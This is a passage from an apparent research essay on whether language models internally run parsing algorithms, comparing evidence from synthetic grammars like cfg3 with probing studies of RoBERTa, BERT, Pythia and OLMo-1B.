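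The match is suggestive, but it covers only two datasets and depends on which grammars are compared. When an algorithm simplified the grammars, a context-free grammar scored best on the small dataset too, although it no longer enforced the hierarchical rule.

### Why a hierarchical rule does not identify an algorithm

The Bayesian argument concerns what a model learns, and dynamic programming is a claim about how it computes the answer. Ahuja and colleagues make this distinction themselves and claim nothing about the algorithm inside their models. (They did use the inside-outside algorithm, but only to fit the rule probabilities of their own grammars.)

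A model can follow the hierarchical rule in these tests without parsing. In "my zebra by the yaks swims", the subject is the first noun, so a model that copied the number of the first noun to the main verb would be right. For the two walrus sentences, a model would only need to move the first auxiliary that does not follow "who" or "that". These shortcuts would fail on harder sentences, but a model that passed those could still be using a CKY chart, an Earley parser or a single stack. These methods differ most when there are competing analyses to store, and the agreement sentences have few.

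### From synthetic grammars to English

Conclusions from cfg3 may not hold for English because the two differ in several ways. A treebank sentence of 25 words has 325 spans, while a typical cfg3f string of 250 symbols has 31,375. English grammar allows many parses of a sentence, but the meanings of the words usually make one far more likely. The three terminals of cfg3 provide no such information. A model of English may therefore get most of the benefit of parsing from cues that take less computation to use.

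The missing grammar causes a separate problem. Zhao and colleagues' learned PCFG, run with exact inside-outside, recovers treebank phrases with an F1 of about 79, while the linear classifiers on RoBERTa reach 82.6. The scores use different measures, but they suggest that RoBERTa already contains information about English phrases that the PCFG lacks. If a model's hidden states didn't match the PCFG's chart, we couldn't tell whether the model had failed to run the algorithm or was running it with a better grammar.

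There are also good reasons to expect some transfer. The architecture and training objective are the same, and the best prediction of the next word is still an average over all possible parses, weighted by their probabilities. English also allows phrases to nest inside phrases of the same kind, which layered grammars do not. Skills seem to carry over at least from formal languages to natural ones. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) reports that Hu and colleagues found in 2025 that training first on hierarchical formal languages helps models generalise linguistically when they later learn natural language.

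Rohweder and colleagues trained one transformer on text from a grammar with phrase structure and another on text where each word depends only on the few words before it. Only the first developed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. These heads developed on a schedule similar to that in OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model trained on natural text. But copying what followed a repeated word is not parsing, so the similarity is weak evidence of how the grammar-trained model or OLMo-1B handles phrases.

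The order in which structure appears across layers is more relevant. In Pythia-70m, word detectors appear in early layers and syntactic features in late ones. Arps and colleagues' classifiers for phrase labels work best on the middle layers of RoBERTa and BERT. In Rohweder and colleagues' grammar-trained model, a structural probe works best on layers 5 to 10, where it recovers about 90% of the links in the true tree. Models trained on cfg3 also build short phrases before long ones. This pattern is evidence that both natural-language and grammar-trained models assemble larger units from smaller ones, but it doesn't distinguish a chart parser from an incremental parser that does the same.

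Redundancy can hide the effect of erasing a chart entry, so it would also complicate any test for a chart in a model of English. When Rohweder and colleagues switched off a layer in either the grammar-trained model or OLMo-1B, the next layer partly compensated, a response called the Hydra effect.
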